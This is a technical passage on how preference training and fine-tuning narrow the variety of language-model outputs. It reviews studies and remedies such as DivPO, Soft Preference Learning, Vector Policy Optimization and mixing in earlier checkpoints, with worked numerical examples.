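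Other evidence also suggests that supervised fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model's responses less varied. Springer, Advani and colleagues (*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, 2026) found that stories became less varied as a model fitted its fine-tuning data more closely, and that adding more examples of the same kind made this worse. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among released instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally wrote less varied stories. Asking for several stories at once restored only some of the lost variety.

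One remedy is to label documents with topics and other features during pretraining, then fine-tune the model without changing how it chooses labels. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base and fine-tuned versions. Few RLHF teams could use this method because it has to begin in pretraining.

### Losing the ability to argue the other side

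One-sided training can also make a model less able to give a view missing from its usual responses when a developer asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of everyday decisions that turn on cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. The study doesn't show which stage of a normal pipeline matters most, because they applied each method separately, towards the same kind of goal.

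After a small part of the first pass through the data, models trained with supervised fine-tuning chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions. With further training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to take the other side. A weaker KL penalty made this worse under both DPO and RLHF. The models followed these instructions for longer when they answered in their own words, so a request for contrasting responses may still work after they start to fail a multiple-choice test.

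Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Briefly fine-tuning the model to identify the matching answer restored much of this ability and mostly preserved the trained default. The original training was deliberately extreme, and nearly every setup favored only one side. Ordinary post-training should therefore do less damage.

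### Models can also be too varied

A post-trained model isn't always less varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues compared the two by collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. When exact matches are rare, they used the responses' average similarity. They then divided the model's value by the human value. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than they are.

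Before fine-tuning on human responses, three of the four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, the four medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1. Fine-tuning moved the medians towards 1 from either direction. The paper also proves that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1.

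This fits the Olmo results, because supervised fine-tuning on two models' outputs narrows a policy, while fine-tuning on a broad sample of human answers can widen it. But it doesn't rule out narrowing under RLHF, because preference training aims for high reward rather than for matching the distribution of human answers. It is therefore useful to measure a policy's variety before trying to increase it. If the policy already varies more than people do, rewarding more variety is likely to add answers that nobody wants.

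### Choosing rarer good responses

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss and changes which responses go into each pair. Lanchantin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Sample a set of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Take the range from the lowest score to the highest, and set a threshold $\rho$ as a percentage of it.
3. Put responses within $\rho$ of the top in the chosen pool, and those within $\rho$ of the bottom in the rejected pool.
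4. Pair the most unusual response in the chosen pool with the most common kind in the rejected pool.

A response counts as unusual if the policy gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the set, or if a judge model picks it out.

The earlier candidates for the public-speaking question scored 2.0 for a plan, 1.9 for advice to practise, 1.6 for an exercise, 1.4 for reassurance, 0.2 for a blunt tip and −2.0 for a broken plan. If we add a lazy "Just practise more" at −1.4 and set $\rho$ to 25%, the chosen pool contains everything that scores at least 1.0, and the rejected pool contains the broken plan and the lazy answer. Ordinary best-against-worst selection pairs the good plan with the broken one. DivPO pairs the exercise, the rarest good answer, with the lazy version of the advice the policy gives most often.

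The chosen response in this example scores 0.4 less than the best one available. This lower score is the method's direct drawback, and $\rho$ limits how large the drop can be. At $\rho = 0$, DivPO is the same as best-against-worst selection.

In the test with fictional people, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. When DivPO and DPO both generated new responses during training, DivPO improved the average variety of names, cities and occupations by up to 45.6% over DPO, and a reward model scored DivPO's output higher. On the story keyword task, DivPO increased variety by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

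These tasks favour the method because a rare name is no worse than a common one. Advice, however, may be rare because it is bad. The quality of advice then depends entirely on the reward model, which tends to be least reliable on unusual responses. A response can also have low probability only because its wording is odd, so for advice it would be better to measure the rarity of the main idea.

### Separate weights for variety and closeness

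Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two halves of the KL penalty their own weights. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\alpha$ now controls variety and $\beta$ controls closeness to the starting model. Setting them equal gives ordinary RLHF. There is also a version for preference pairs, which needs no separate reward model:

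$$\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and training maximises the average over all pairs. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

If 80% of people prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often, the trained model favors the preferred answer by about a million to one at $\alpha = 0.1$, 1,024 to one at $\alpha = 0.2$, 16 to one at $\alpha = 0.5$, and four to one at $\alpha = 1$, which matches the population's split.

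The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a temperature for whole responses. To compare it with ordinary temperature, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then prompted it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor. The DPO model repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that weren't words, and one example ended in fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning at $\alpha/\beta = 2$ increased variety by a similar amount with much less garbled text.

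One argument for applying temperature to whole responses is that it preserves their order, so the most probable response stays the most probable. Ordinary temperature changes each token's probabilities separately and doesn't guarantee this. But preserving the order isn't enough to keep text fluent, because flattening the distribution makes every rare text relatively more likely, and garbled texts vastly outnumber good ones. The case for the method therefore depends on the experimental results.

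Quality still falls when $\alpha$ is large, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and $\alpha = 1$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 2 means $\alpha = 0.2$, and the 20% minority would get only about one answer in 1,000. Even a setting that makes stories visibly more varied can fall far short of representing people's preferences.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ has a different drawback. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset used here, and researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. A policy that reproduced every split in proportion would reproduce the errors too. Exaggerating the majority somewhat helps cancel them out, as a majority vote does. A developer therefore needs repeated judgements to know whether a 20% minority reflects a real preference.

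### Rewarding a set for its range

Vector Policy Optimization (VPO) changes what the policy learns to produce. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, train a model to write several answers in one text and reward the answers as a set. Instead of one score, each answer $y$ gets a list of scores $\mathbf{r}(y)$, such as one per test that a program should pass. The reward for a set $S$ is

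$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{y \in S}\; w \cdot \mathbf{r}(y)\right]$$

where $w$ is a random set of weights that sum to 1. For each draw of $w$, only the best answer counts. In training, the method averages over several draws, and the same draws apply to every set in a GRPO group so that the comparison is fair.

Suppose public-speaking advice is judged on two criteria, practical use and comfort. An exercise scores 1.0 on practical use and 0.2 on comfort, reassurance scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a compromise scores 0.65 on both. With equal weights, the compromise scores 0.65 and the other two score 0.60 each, so ordinary training favours the compromise. Two copies of the compromise score 0.65 as a set, while the exercise and the reassurance together score 0.80, because one of them does well whichever criterion has more weight. The wider range lowers the average response's score by 0.05 under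 equal weights.

The researchers tested VPO with sets of three answers on mazes, questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the use of software tools. VPO matched or beat the strongest single-score methods on the best of $k$ responses, and its advantage grew with $k$. It also did better on a programming benchmark. The baselines show that both parts of the method matter. When training on sets used fixed weights, the variety of the answers soon stopped growing.

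None of these tasks used people's preferences. RLHF could supply separate scores for criteria such as accuracy, brevity and warmth, but VPO would reward only differences that the criteria capture. If an exercise and a six-week plan got the same scores, VPO would not reward the model for producing both. VPO suits best-of-n, where a developer can select from the whole set, better than a chatbot that gives only one answer, which may favor criteria that matter little to the user.

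### Keeping an earlier checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to keep an earlier checkpoint and use it to write some of the candidates, which requires no new training method. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning had 62% of the base model's variety, compared with 34% for the finished model.

If the finished policy gives an exercise in 4% of its responses and an earlier checkpoint does so in 20%, a set of four responses from the policy has a 15% chance of including at least one exercise. Replacing one of the four with a response from the checkpoint raises that chance to 29%, and replacing two raises it to 41%.

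Using the base model to generate candidates lowers their quality considerably. The Olmo base model solved 56% of grade-school maths problems per attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model, and the finished models' stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. With 16 attempts per maths problem, though, every model found a correct answer to 94% to 97% of the problems. The base model's lower average therefore hardly matters if a program can recognise the right answer, but raters who have to read every candidate would have to read all the poor ones too.

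The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning is therefore a better source than the base model for most preference data. Drawing one response in four from this checkpoint is a cautious start. If those responses score half a point lower on average, the whole set's average falls by only an eighth of a point. As with other mixtures of sources, the checkpoint's responses should win some comparisons as well as lose them. If the number of distinct ideas falls steadily from one policy to the next, the earlier checkpoint should be added before the next round of comparisons.
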